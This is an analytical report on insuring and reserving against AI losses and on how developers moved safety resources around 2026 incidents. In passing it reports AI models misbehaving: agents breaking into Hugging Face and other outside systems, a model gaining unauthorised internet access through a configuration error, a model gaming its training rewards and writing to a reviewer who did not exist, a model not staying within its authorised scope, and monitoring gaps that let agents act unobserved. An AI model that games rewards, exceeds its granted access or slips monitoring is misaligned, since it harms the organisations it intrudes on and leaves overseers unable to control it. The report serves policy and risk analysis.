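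Most businesses that use AI still rely on ordinary insurance policies written before insurers considered AI. These policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI losses, and Aon estimates that such "silent" cover accounts for more than 90% of insured AI risk. A dispute over whether it applies may take years to resolve, so developers and their customers can't safely treat it as a reserve.

Insurers have begun to remove this cover. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for much of the US market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Bloomberg Law reports that by the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states. According to CSIS, state regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests. Some proposed wording is very broad. The American insurer W.R. Berkley, for example, proposed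 excluding any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a policyholder could lose cover because of a false allegation that AI was involved.

CSIS describes this as a retreat, but most of it hasn't reached customers yet. Many filings only give an insurer permission to use an exclusion later. AIG, for example, has secured that option but says it has no current plans to use it. Bloomberg Law's article reasonably advises companies to worry more, for now, about older exclusions, such as those for data loss and professional services, because insurers can already use them to reject claims involving AI. Customers' brokers are also resisting the new wording. Marsh has told insurers that if they exclude AI, it will recommend their competitors to its clients.

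Cyber insurers, by contrast, are explicitly adding AI to their policies. But the limits can be low. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a $5 million policy that would pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. A policy may also be worded to cover only losses caused by an intruder. In April 2026, a coding agent with valid credentials deleted the production databases of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds. Such a policy might pay nothing for that loss because there was no attacker.

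A few insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re agrees with the customer on an acceptable error rate for a system and pays if the system performs worse, with a limit of up to $50 million. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company also offers up to $50 million, and Armilla offers up to $25 million. At $10 million an incident, $50 million covers five of the 24 incidents the invented developer expects. Some policies cover only the exact model the customer declared when buying the policy, so cover could lapse each time a developer replaces its model.

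These policies may be more useful for the inspection beforehand than for the payout. Insurers often test an AI system before they cover it, and customers and regulators learn something from an outsider's willingness to risk money on it. This gives a developer a reason to buy a small policy even when it could easily pay the same amount itself.

Exclusions in customers' policies also expose developers to claims, because a customer whose insurer refuses to pay has more reason to sue the company that made the model. OpenAI's standard terms limit what a business customer can recover to the fees it paid in the previous twelve months, and Anthropic has similar terms. But these terms bind only those who signed them. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI when OpenAI's agents broke in, and it afterwards asked for $100 million worth of computing power for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed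 when CSIS published its paper. Anthropic concedes in the risk summary of its prospectus that both its contracts and its insurance "may be insufficient", as quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

### How large a reserve to hold

A developer can't reserve enough for every imaginable loss, so it must choose how often it is willing to run out. A reserve at 99% confidence covers a year's losses in 99 years out of 100. EU rules require insurers to hold enough capital to cover their losses in 99.5% of years, or all but one year in 200.

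The invented developer expects 24 ordinary incidents next year at $10 million each. The Poisson formula from before gives a 98.7% chance of 35 or fewer incidents and a 99.2% chance of 36 or fewer, so the developer needs enough for 36 incidents, or $360 million, to be 99% confident of covering them. If its prices already allow for the expected $240 million, the reserve only has to add $120 million.

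The severe event, which has a 1% yearly chance and would cost $20 billion, changes the answer. The last column of the table assumes that the developer also spends an extra $74 million on prevention, the amount given by the marginal rule, and that this spending reduces both kinds of risk by the same proportion.

| Confidence | Ordinary incidents only | All losses | All losses, with extra prevention |
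|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $320 million | $330 million | $90 million |
| 99% | $360 million | $20 billion | $110 million |
| 99.5% | $380 million | $20.24 billion | $120 million |
| 99.9% | $400 million | $20.3 billion | $20.05 billion |

Including the severe event adds only $10 million to the reserve at 95%, but multiplies the reserve by more than fifty at 99.5%. The jump comes at exactly 99% because a severe event happens in one year out of 100. A manager who wants a smaller reserve can therefore choose 98% and present that choice as prudent.

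The last column is more troubling because the reserve no longer covers the severe event. Extra prevention makes the developer safer by cutting the yearly chance of that event from 1% to about 0.2%, but the reserve at 99.5% confidence falls from $20.24 billion to $120 million. If the event happens, it still costs $20 billion, and the reserve would pay for less than 1% of it. The calculation depends only on whether the event's yearly chance is above or below the 0.5% cut-off, and nobody can tell a 0.2% chance from a 1% chance from a few years of records.

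Ordinary incidents also need a larger reserve if they are more frequent or their costs vary. If the true rate is at the top of the range that last year's six incidents allow, the developer should expect 52 incidents and would need a 99% reserve of about $700 million. If one incident in six costs $50 million and the rest cost $2 million, as in the earlier example, the 99% reserve rises from $360 million to about $500 million, because a few extra $50 million incidents would use up the money quickly.

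The developer would do better to treat the two kinds of loss separately. It could hold $500 million in a captive insurer or a designated fund for ordinary incidents, which it has enough experience to estimate roughly, and review the amount whenever it releases a new model. For the severe event, it should list the funds it could draw on. With $5 billion of assets and the $300 million of insurance that OpenAI reportedly had, it could pay at most $5.3 billion of the $20 billion loss. The people harmed or the government would bear the remaining $14.7 billion or more. Choosing a different percentile would not change that shortfall, so the developer has to prevent the event, run fewer agents or find others to share the cost.

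### The Basel loss multiplier

Bank regulators have a tested way of setting reserves without asking a company to estimate its own worst case. The Basel rule for operational risk starts with the size-based charge described earlier, which it calls the business indicator component, or BIC. The bank multiplies this by:

multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (LC/BIC)^0.8)

LC, the loss component, is 15 times the bank's average annual operational loss over the previous ten years. When LC equals BIC, the expression in brackets is e, so the multiplier is 1. If the bank had no losses, the multiplier is ln(e − 1), or 0.54, so the largest possible discount is 46%. When LC is twice BIC, the multiplier is 1.24. The power of 0.8 and the logarithm make the charge rise ever more slowly as losses grow, which keeps one bad decade from making it too large to meet.

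Suppose the invented developer were a bank with a size-based charge of $270 million. The table shows how much it would have to hold after different ten-year loss records. The last row covers ten years of $60 million in ordinary losses plus one severe event.

| Average annual loss | LC | Multiplier | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | 0.54 | $146 million |
| $18 million | $270 million | 1.00 | $270 million |
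| $36 million | $540 million | 1.24 | $335 million |
| $60 million | $900 million | 1.47 | $396 million |
| $2,060 million | $30,900 million | 3.83 | $1,034 million |

This works fairly well for ordinary incidents. A developer with average losses of $60 million has to hold $396 million, enough to cover more than six typical years of losses, and it can lower the requirement by having fewer incidents. The requirement is almost useless for the severe event. The developer has to hold $396 million before the event and about $1 billion after losing $20 billion. Both amounts are too small, and the increase comes when the developer can least afford it.

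Like Australia, the European Union leaves loss history out. Since January 2025 it has fixed the multiplier at 1 for every bank, so that banks in all member states face the same simple calculation. The United Kingdom will do the same from January 2027. Its regulator doubted that past losses reliably predict future ones, and its supervisors can still demand more capital from an individual bank that looks risky. Fixing the multiplier also avoids raising a bank's capital requirement because of losses in a business it sold years ago.

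In July 2023, American regulators proposed a version in which losses could raise the multiplier above 1 but a clean record could not lower it below 1. In September 2024, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said he would instead recommend leaving loss history out. Regulators had adopted neither version by the end of 2025.

The 2023 version suits AI developers better than the original. With a minimum of 1, a year with few incidents can't reduce the reserve below what the developer's size requires, while frequent incidents still increase it. Like any rule based on losses, it would give developers a reason to hide incidents, which is easier in AI than in banking, where auditors can check the payments. An AI version would also need a better measure of size. Banks use income and other items from their accounts, but a developer could give away a dangerous model and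 earn almost nothing from it.

### Compulsory insurance and nuclear-style pools

Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. He argues that insurers would inspect developers before covering them, and that developers would have to spend money on safety or pay higher premiums. Compulsory insurance would also help compensate the victims of a small developer that might otherwise go bankrupt and leave them with nothing.

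A government can't make companies buy cover that nobody sells. If the law required $20 billion of insurance today, it would in effect ban frontier AI development. If it required $50 million, developers could comply right away, but they would be covered for only 0.25% of the losses from the severe event. A low requirement might still be worthwhile for the inspections.

But those inspections may not be very strict. CSIS discusses a 2025 study by the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the policy scholar Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurance largely failed to make companies more secure. Insurers competed on price and coverage, rarely checked their customers' defences properly, and reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped finance more attacks. CSIS replies that those insurers lacked shared incident data and independent inspectors, and that governments could provide both for AI. This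 is plausible, but it means compulsory insurance would have to come after those reforms, and the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature even without them.

Insurers have some commercial reason to move faster this time. LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), a report on American liability law, argues that AI may shrink traditional markets such as car insurance while creating new markets for AI agent and cybersecurity insurance.

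The nuclear model combines compulsory insurance with a shared pool and a limit on liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators buy about $500 million of private cover for each site. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute to the pool, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Operators aren't liable for losses above that total, and Congress has to decide what to do about them. Owners pay most of the money only after an accident, so they don't have to keep billions of dollars set aside.

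AI developers could copy this arrangement. Suppose ten companies like the invented one each promise to pay up to $2 billion if any of them has a severe event. Together they could pay the full $20 billion, and a company with $5 billion of assets would survive paying its share. Pooling wouldn't reduce the average loss. If each company has a 1% yearly chance of an event, each should expect to pay an average of $200 million a year, the same as its expected loss without the pool.

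The companies would probably not join the pool voluntarily. Limited liability caps the hypothetical developer's losses, so its expected cost from the event is only $50 million a year, and joining would raise that to $200 million. The extra $150 million is harm that outsiders would otherwise bear, which is a good argument for making membership compulsory.

The main objection is that a nuclear accident happens in one place. CSIS notes that the United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites and under one regulator, whereas businesses have built AI models into millions of processes that no single regulator oversees. It would be hard to decide when an AI event began, which losses it caused, and how much the developer and the company using its model should each pay. These decisions are easier for an event like the attack on Hugging Face, in which a developer's own agents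 broke into one organisation, than for a subtle fault that leads to wrong diagnoses for thousands of patients.

A pool also depends on its members not failing together. If two of the ten developers had a severe event in the same year, they would need $40 billion from a pool of $20 billion. If all ten did, they would need $200 billion. Developers might well fail together because they use similar training methods and sometimes the same outside testers. Careful members would also subsidize careless ones unless contributions depended on each developer's exposure and safeguards, which somebody would have to measure.

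Governments can cover losses that an insurance pool can't. After terrorist attacks drove insurers out of the market, Britain set up Pool Re in 1993 and the United States passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002. The US act commits federal money once losses pass a certain level. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare similar support for catastrophic AI losses, but first build an incident database and license independent inspectors. China has gone further in using public policy to make insurance available. Its March 2026 guidelines call for dedicated risk reserves in priority technologies, including AI.

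That order makes sense, because a public guarantee without inspections would let developers keep the profits from running more agents while taxpayers covered the worst losses. A government could reduce this problem by charging developers for the guarantee in advance. If the chance of the invented developer's severe event really is 1%, a fair yearly premium on the $14.7 billion it can't pay itself would be $147 million. The premium would be about $29 million at 0.2% and about $735 million at 5%, so the government would face the same uncertainty that keeps private insurers away.

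## How developers' safety resources moved around the incidents of 2026

Insurance and public guarantees are still too small to push developers into spending more on safety, so their own managers decide when to spend more. The timing of the changes they made in 2026 helps show whether they act only after failures. Many changes followed the July attack on Hugging Face, the year's main incident, but two of the largest came months before it.

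| Date in 2026 | Developer | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview | The model was learning to game its rewards |
| February to June | Anthropic | Held Mythos back from the public | The model was too dangerous |
| April | Anthropic | Moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | Exposure was growing faster than defences |
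| April | Anthropic | Froze its training environments for about a month | Faults were outpacing reviewers |
| July | OpenAI | Stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using internet tools | The Hugging Face attack |
| By August | Anthropic | Paused outside hacking tests and higher-risk training environments | Its own incidents during hacking tests |
| 7 August | OpenAI | Paused work on its Astra model that fell short of new security rules, and monitored all of Astra's work as an agent | Astra might have critical hacking ability |
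| 18 August (announced) | OpenAI | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest run on hold | The Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra |
| September (announced) | Meta | Delayed its Muse model | Safety and security concerns |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Stopped training its most capable models | A research model had reached the internet |
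| Late September (reported) | OpenAI | Shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| 26 October (disclosed) | Anthropic | Delayed the start of training for its next model by more than a month | Protection against theft |
| 30 November (announced) | Anthropic | Delayed its next model by at least six weeks and began moving over 100 more staff to safety work | A higher safety standard, with no incident behind it |

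### Promises and resources before July

In February, Anthropic softened the wording of its commitment to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities in its models, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that on 7 July, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk, and its reviewers share many of its concerns, but this finding is fairly easy to check because the companies publish their policies.

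A weaker pledge leaves more to managers' judgement, because it removes a rule that would have forced a delay after a worrying test, before the model had hurt anyone. It does not by itself move money or staff. All four companies loosened these rules before the summer's break-ins became public, as one would expect if caution depends on incidents. Competition explains the loosening equally well, since a promise to pause is a greater disadvantage when rivals are close behind.

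OpenAI was also moving resources, though it is less clear that safety lost any. Ten current and former employees said early in the year that the company had shifted resources from experimental research to the language models behind ChatGPT, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a reprint of a Financial Times report. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this and said long-term research still took most of its compute and investment. The work that reportedly lacked resources was mainly on video, images and continuous learning, and a company could cut all of that without cutting its safety work. The departure most closely related to safety was that of Andrea Vallone, who led research on how models should behave and left for Anthropic. Two people familiar with her departure said she had an "impossible" task, protecting the mental health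 of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT.

Over the same months, Anthropic gave up training time and sales. In February it rolled back three days of training on Mythos Preview after staff saw the model writing notes to a reviewer who, in many tasks, didn't exist. It also held Mythos back until June. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on the company. That four-month delay was far longer than any pause that followed the July attack. But delaying a release is different from stopping training, because the developer can keep using the model and working on the next one.

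The April reassignments came about three months before the attack. Anthropic says its security team began a company-wide effort in early April to harden its defences. The effort took priority over research where necessary, and researchers and product engineers moved to security and safeguards. Anthropic's exposure was growing because employees were using many more autonomous agents than its access controls and monitoring could handle, and new infrastructure was arriving too quickly for a security operation of fixed size. Anthropic also thought Mythos had become capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, which is closer to a finding about capability.

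Most of the teams had already met Anthropic's conditions for returning to their old work by early summer, but press coverage has obscured the order of events. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, which covers Anthropic's response to the summer's incidents, reports that the company "is reallocating resources toward model security" and then describes the 150 engineers. A reader could easily conclude that the incidents caused the move.

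The month-long freeze on training environments was more reactive, prompted by two near misses. Reviewers couldn't keep up with the faulty environments, and Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally trained on models' written reasoning in a fraction of runs, which it feared could teach a model to hide its thinking. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

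The spring effort was large, but it missed the area where Anthropic's failures happened. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards, and the largest gap was in evaluations run by outside firms. A developer can evidently spend more on safety because its exposure is growing and still not know where the next failure will be.

### Pauses and delays after July

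Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. This is the clearest case in 2026 of an incident moving resources, because OpenAI named the cause, acted at once and restricted the same kind of activity that had gone wrong.

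The Astra decision shows that a developer can also act on test results, under a rule it wrote years before the incident. On 6 August, OpenAI concluded from internal evaluations and expert assessments that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in the unreleased model, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published in December 2023, sets this threshold. It required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra had taken no part in the attack. OpenAI had also strengthened safeguards in June 2025, when its models were approaching a lower threshold for biology.

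OpenAI gave two accounts of the wider pause it announced on 18 August. Its public post cited both the attack and the evidence about Astra. But it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*), although it said the incident had underscored their urgency. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI had already planned the safeguards and the attack led it to introduce them sooner. The company also had a reason to play down the attack, since spending prompted by a failure looks less responsible than spending planned in advance.

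The dates weakly suggest that the attack was a more likely trigger for OpenAI's two-week pause than the company's conclusion about Astra. OpenAI gave no start date but described the pause in the past tense. If the pause had ended by 18 August, it began by 4 August, before the company reached that conclusion. But early results from the Astra evaluations may already have arrived by then, and Axios later described the pause as something OpenAI "had committed to", which would also fit a pause that was still running.

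Anthropic's public statements made its own pauses hard to see. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused outside hacking tests, briefly paused internal ones, and stopped higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by then, so the pause had probably begun before the Axios report. Anthropic could reply that its earlier statement was about pausing because of advancing capabilities, whereas it had stopped these environments to install monitoring and repair their containment. That difference is real, but an outsider relying on Anthropic's statements in mid-August would have recorded no pause.

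In September, a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use restarted on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI used teams of agents to test its defences and repaired the previously unknown flaws they found. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that in late September the company also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

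Anthropic first disclosed its next delay in the prospectus it published on 26 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company had put off the initial training of a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its models' weights and other intellectual property from theft. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) also covers four cases in which models had reached outside systems, and describes them as previously undisclosed. These cases closely match the four incidents that Anthropic had found by August, so they are not evidence of a new failure in October. Anthropic did not give the incidents as a reason for the delay.

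On 30 November, Amodei announced the delay of at least six weeks. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he said it was meant "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" and was not due to a specific incident or concern. Tech Trenches argues that this was the same delay as the one in the prospectus. That seems likely, since both concerned the initial training of the next model and lasted more than a month. If so, counting them separately would exaggerate how much time Anthropic gave up.

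In November Anthropic moved more than 100 employees, about 2% of its September workforce, compared with just under 3% for the product engineers moved in April. The November group had been doing work closer to the frontier. It came from the teams that build Anthropic's models and included several senior leaders, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Dozens of other technical staff had already moved in the preceding months. By then Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, as Mathur reports, and had begun training its most sensitive models on highly restricted computing clusters. Even without an incident, it was partly responding to weaknesses it had already discovered.

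### Google, Meta and xAI

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, and other developers may have behaved differently. Google did not disclose its Gemini model's May break-ins until September. If its managers knew earlier and increased the safety budget over the summer, nobody outside the company could have linked the increase to the break-ins.

Meta has a somewhat fuller record. It rose from sixth to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's July ranking. In early August it disclosed that a model in development had hacked into an outside system after a mistake by an independent testing company, according to Rep. Lieu's office's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). By mid-September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was citing a delay of the company's Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says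 Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The delay became public after the incident, but Zuckerberg's general explanation doesn't establish that the incident caused it. Meta's July rise isn't firm evidence of more safety resources either, since a company can climb the ranking when others fall.

xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the same ranking, received a failing grade and didn't answer the institute's survey. Its resources are therefore the hardest to follow. The developers that publish the most about their safety work may well be the ones that respond most to incidents and test results. If so, the dates in the table overstate how responsive the industry is as a whole.

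### Whether the resources stayed in place

Most of the teams in Anthropic's spring effort had met its exit conditions by early summer, so many of the 150 engineers were probably back at their old jobs by the time of the July attack. But the company kept much of what they had built. Fewer people and automated accounts had standing access to sensitive systems, and its computing clusters blocked outgoing traffic by default. Protection therefore stayed higher than before the effort, even though the number of people working on safety had probably fallen again.

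The pauses after July also ended quickly. By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed most of its paused training and, under new rules, outside hacking tests, though some high-risk environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Its September pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI's new monitoring is a longer-lasting commitment because it uses computing power whenever the models it covers are running.

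It is harder to judge whether OpenAI resumed too early. About a month after it announced the August pause, another model gained unauthorised internet access. Three weeks after training restarted in October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that an earlier pilot review had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had since repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the repairs.

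None of this shows developers cutting safety resources because incidents had become rare. They ended the pauses after installing new controls, and incidents were still coming to light in the autumn. By late October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity after a broad review of its agents' activity since July. Anthropic's latest reassignments are too recent to judge. The dozens of staff it moved first are on safety work "indefinitely", in Nolan's words, which could mean for years or only that nobody has set an end date. The best test would be a year or two with few incidents and strong competition, which hasn't happened since the attack.

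### Which explanation fits best

Incidents best explain the emergency measures. OpenAI restricted internet access after its agents misused it, and Anthropic paused external hacking tests after models broke into real systems during them. Each measure addressed the failure that preceded it, which is stronger evidence of a link than timing alone, because a general increase in safety spending would not necessarily have started with these measures. Incidents also affected developers that hadn't caused them. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to conduct its own review and strengthen its sandboxes, although nothing had broken out of them in Anthropic's own incidents.

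The direct cost of an incident poorly explains the size of the response. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably used between $4 million and $15 million of compute to investigate the attack. Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic spent at least about $33 million a day on research and internal computing in the first half of 2026, so at a company of that size the investigation would cost less than half a day's spending. A two-week pause makes more sense if the attack convinced managers that a much worse one was possible than if they only wanted to avoid another such bill.

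Even without an attack, capability findings were enough to prompt the first restrictions on Astra and the decision to hold back Mythos. They don't explain why four developers had weakened the rules that linked such findings to a pause. After July, their effect is also hard to separate from that of incidents. OpenAI's published threshold gave it a reason to slow Astra in August regardless of what had happened at Hugging Face. But the attack had just shown how inadequate OpenAI's existing controls were, so the company may have demanded stricter ones than it would have in June.

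Growing exposure is the strongest explanation for Anthropic's April reassignments. The July attack came too late to cause them, and Anthropic hadn't yet discovered its own January incident. But the evidence comes from a post that Anthropic published on 31 August, when it had good reason to show that it had acted early. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos in April, on the day Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic dates the start of its effort only to "early April", so it's unclear which came first, and the breach may have added urgency even if the work had already begun.

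Exposure rises gradually, but most of the changes in the table were abrupt. Rising exposure could still explain them, because a company can tolerate growing strain for months and then reassign 150 people in a week. The timing of each change still needs another explanation, such as a review deadline, a near miss or a new model.

Outside pressure is the hardest explanation to test because it worked in both directions. In August, Axios, citing The Information, reported that some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings. In September, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) cited three sources who said the company was considering releasing a new model before its expected listing to counter GPT-6 Astra's momentum. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three days after that report and ten days after Amodei called for the industry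 to slow down.

Anthropic also faced pressure to be cautious. American lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any developer could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation, which helps explain why it would respond to a failure at OpenAI. In the days around its listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters. If the November delay was the one in the October prospectus, though, Anthropic had decided on it before the declaration and the protest, so they could have affected only how it presented the delay.

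The listing could have influenced even the April effort. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026) and must have started preparing it earlier. A company about to disclose its finances to investors has reason to fix its security first. There is no direct evidence that Anthropic had this motive, but the dates don't rule it out.

The strongest argument that the listing affected later decisions is based on which work Anthropic chose to delay. Tech Trenches observes that Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models ten days before trading began, but delayed a model whose training hadn't started and which would have earned nothing for some time. Anthropic could therefore announce a safety delay without reducing that quarter's sales. However, it warned investors that such pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors.

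Investors' reaction doesn't settle the matter either. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them regardless of the delay because the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes at that day's close. The rise may suggest that investors didn't see the six-week delay as a serious loss, but the forced buying makes this uncertain.

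The April reassignments came before the July attack, so the attack can't have caused them, and their timing disproves the claim that Anthropic moves safety resources only after a public failure. The causes of the August changes can't be separated by timing, because the aftermath of the attack, the Astra results, new disclosures from several developers and threats of legislation all came within a few weeks. The timing also doesn't show what OpenAI would have done without the attack. Public dates undercount earlier work, too. Anthropic described its April effort in detail only because it was explaining its response to the incidents, so similar efforts at developers with no incidents to explain may have gone unreported.

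People with access to the companies' internal plans could check some of this, such as whether Anthropic's managers ordered the April effort before the reported breach of Mythos, or when OpenAI's two-week pause began. Both companies have promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as an employee. But thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they have only partly delivered this, because they also want to protect their intellectual property.

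## Why organisations spend after failures and cut back in quiet periods

As of 2026, the record is too short to show what AI developers will do with their safety budgets over several quiet years. Homeowners, drug makers and space agencies have longer histories, and studies of all three describe people taking danger more seriously after a failure than before it. This has at least four plausible explanations, which call for different remedies, so a board needs to know which one applies to its own company.

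### Prevented losses are invisible

Managers can see that a monitoring team costs $20 million a year, but they can't see the break-ins that would have happened without it. After a few calm years, the team looks like an expense with no return. Early success can make this worse. *After catastrophic failure, why don’t some organizations learn?* in Becker's Hospital Review reports that Francisco Polidoro, a management professor at the University of Texas, thinks a company that quickly prevents a repeat of its last failure gets a false sense of security and eases off.

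If companies cut safety spending mainly because its successes are invisible, they will cut the safeguards whose successes leave no record and keep those whose successes can be counted. For example, a company would keep funding a classifier that logs every escape attempt it blocks, while the engineers who removed old access rights would struggle to justify their funding.

Organisations often fail to learn from near misses, even though these reveal a danger without the damage. In 2002 the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation during launch, and NASA barely investigated because the mission had succeeded. The following year the same fault destroyed the shuttle Columbia and killed its crew of seven. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, a special commission then reviewed 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

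Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested how people respond to near misses. They asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from the failed manager's. In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options than people who didn't. Those who knew seemed to feel safer, though they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

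Invisibility therefore can't be the whole explanation, because people with more information took more risk. Better probability estimates might not change their behaviour either.

People who think of a near miss as a disaster that didn't occur go on to underestimate similar dangers, according to the abstract of *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012), as reproduced in a blog post by Schneier (2015). An internal report that opens by stressing that no customer lost any data probably encourages readers to see the incident that way.

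### People give recent events too much weight

Flood insurance is useful for studying memory because homeowners have no safety department or production targets. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked the number of policies per person in communities across 2,704 American counties from 1990 to 2007. The government sets the price and doesn't raise it for homes that have flooded. Gallagher assumes that each community's underlying risk stayed constant.

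In the year a community flooded, its take-up of flood insurance rose 8% above the previous year's level. The increase peaked at 9% a year later and then declined, and after nine years it was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Most communities have decades of flood records, so a homeowner who used all of them would hardly react to one more flood. Five floods in 50 years is a rate of 10% a year, and a sixth flood the next year raises it only to about 12%. Gallagher couldn't reproduce the observed rise and fall by simulating homeowners who learned from the full record.

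Other details suggest that attention matters more than information. Take-up rose by about the same amount after less costly floods as after more costly ones. It also rose about a third as much in communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with one that had. The increase in these communities was equally large whether or not their flood history resembled that of the flooded community.

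Some of the apparent forgetting may come from new arrivals. Take-up fell quickly in growing communities and stayed fairly high in shrinking ones, although counties with high and low migration did not differ significantly. Similarly, if a developer hires rapidly, the share of its staff who remember an incident could fall even if everyone who was there still remembers it.

The study looked at homeowners, not companies, and a 9% rise is modest, but it suggests a test for companies. If managers give recent events too much weight, the safety budget will rise after a well-publicised failure elsewhere, even one that reveals nothing about the company's own systems. Anthropic's reaction to the Hugging Face attack doesn't show whether its managers did this, because the company's review soon found real incidents of its own.

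### Safety competes with output

Engineers who review training environments can't build products at the same time. In a quiet period, moving them back to product work brings an immediate benefit, and the added risk is hard to see.

Pamela Haunschild, Polidoro and David Chandler examined this conflict at 146 drug companies, 48 of which had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004. An error could be a safety-related withdrawal, a regulator's refusal to approve a drug or a new boxed warning on its label. The University of Texas at Austin's *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* reports that after an error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, did more drug testing and published more articles connected with new trials. They later became less cautious. The university doesn't give the size of these changes.

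The drop in patents is the best evidence that trials and new inventions compete for resources. If managers had only become more worried about safety, they could have run more trials without filing fewer patents. But a regulator's rejection of a drug could also explain both changes, because the company may need more trials to get the drug approved and may have less money for new inventions.

*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* developed its theory from NASA's Challenger and Columbia accidents before testing it on the drug companies. It argues that a serious error pulls a firm towards safety and away from innovation or efficiency, and that the pull weakens with time. Polidoro, a co-author, says no company in the sample managed to focus equally on both. This is a strong claim to base on eight years of data from one industry.

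If companies cut safety work mainly because other work competes for the same resources, cuts will come when output becomes more valuable, such as when a rival releases a better model or computing power runs short. The time since the last incident won't matter much, and a company with spare engineers will probably keep its safety work going through a quiet period. Polidoro gives more weight to complacency. In *Never Again… Until Next Time*, he calls it the most common cause of forgetting, ahead of staff turnover, reorganisation and new leadership.

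### Failures give safety staff authority

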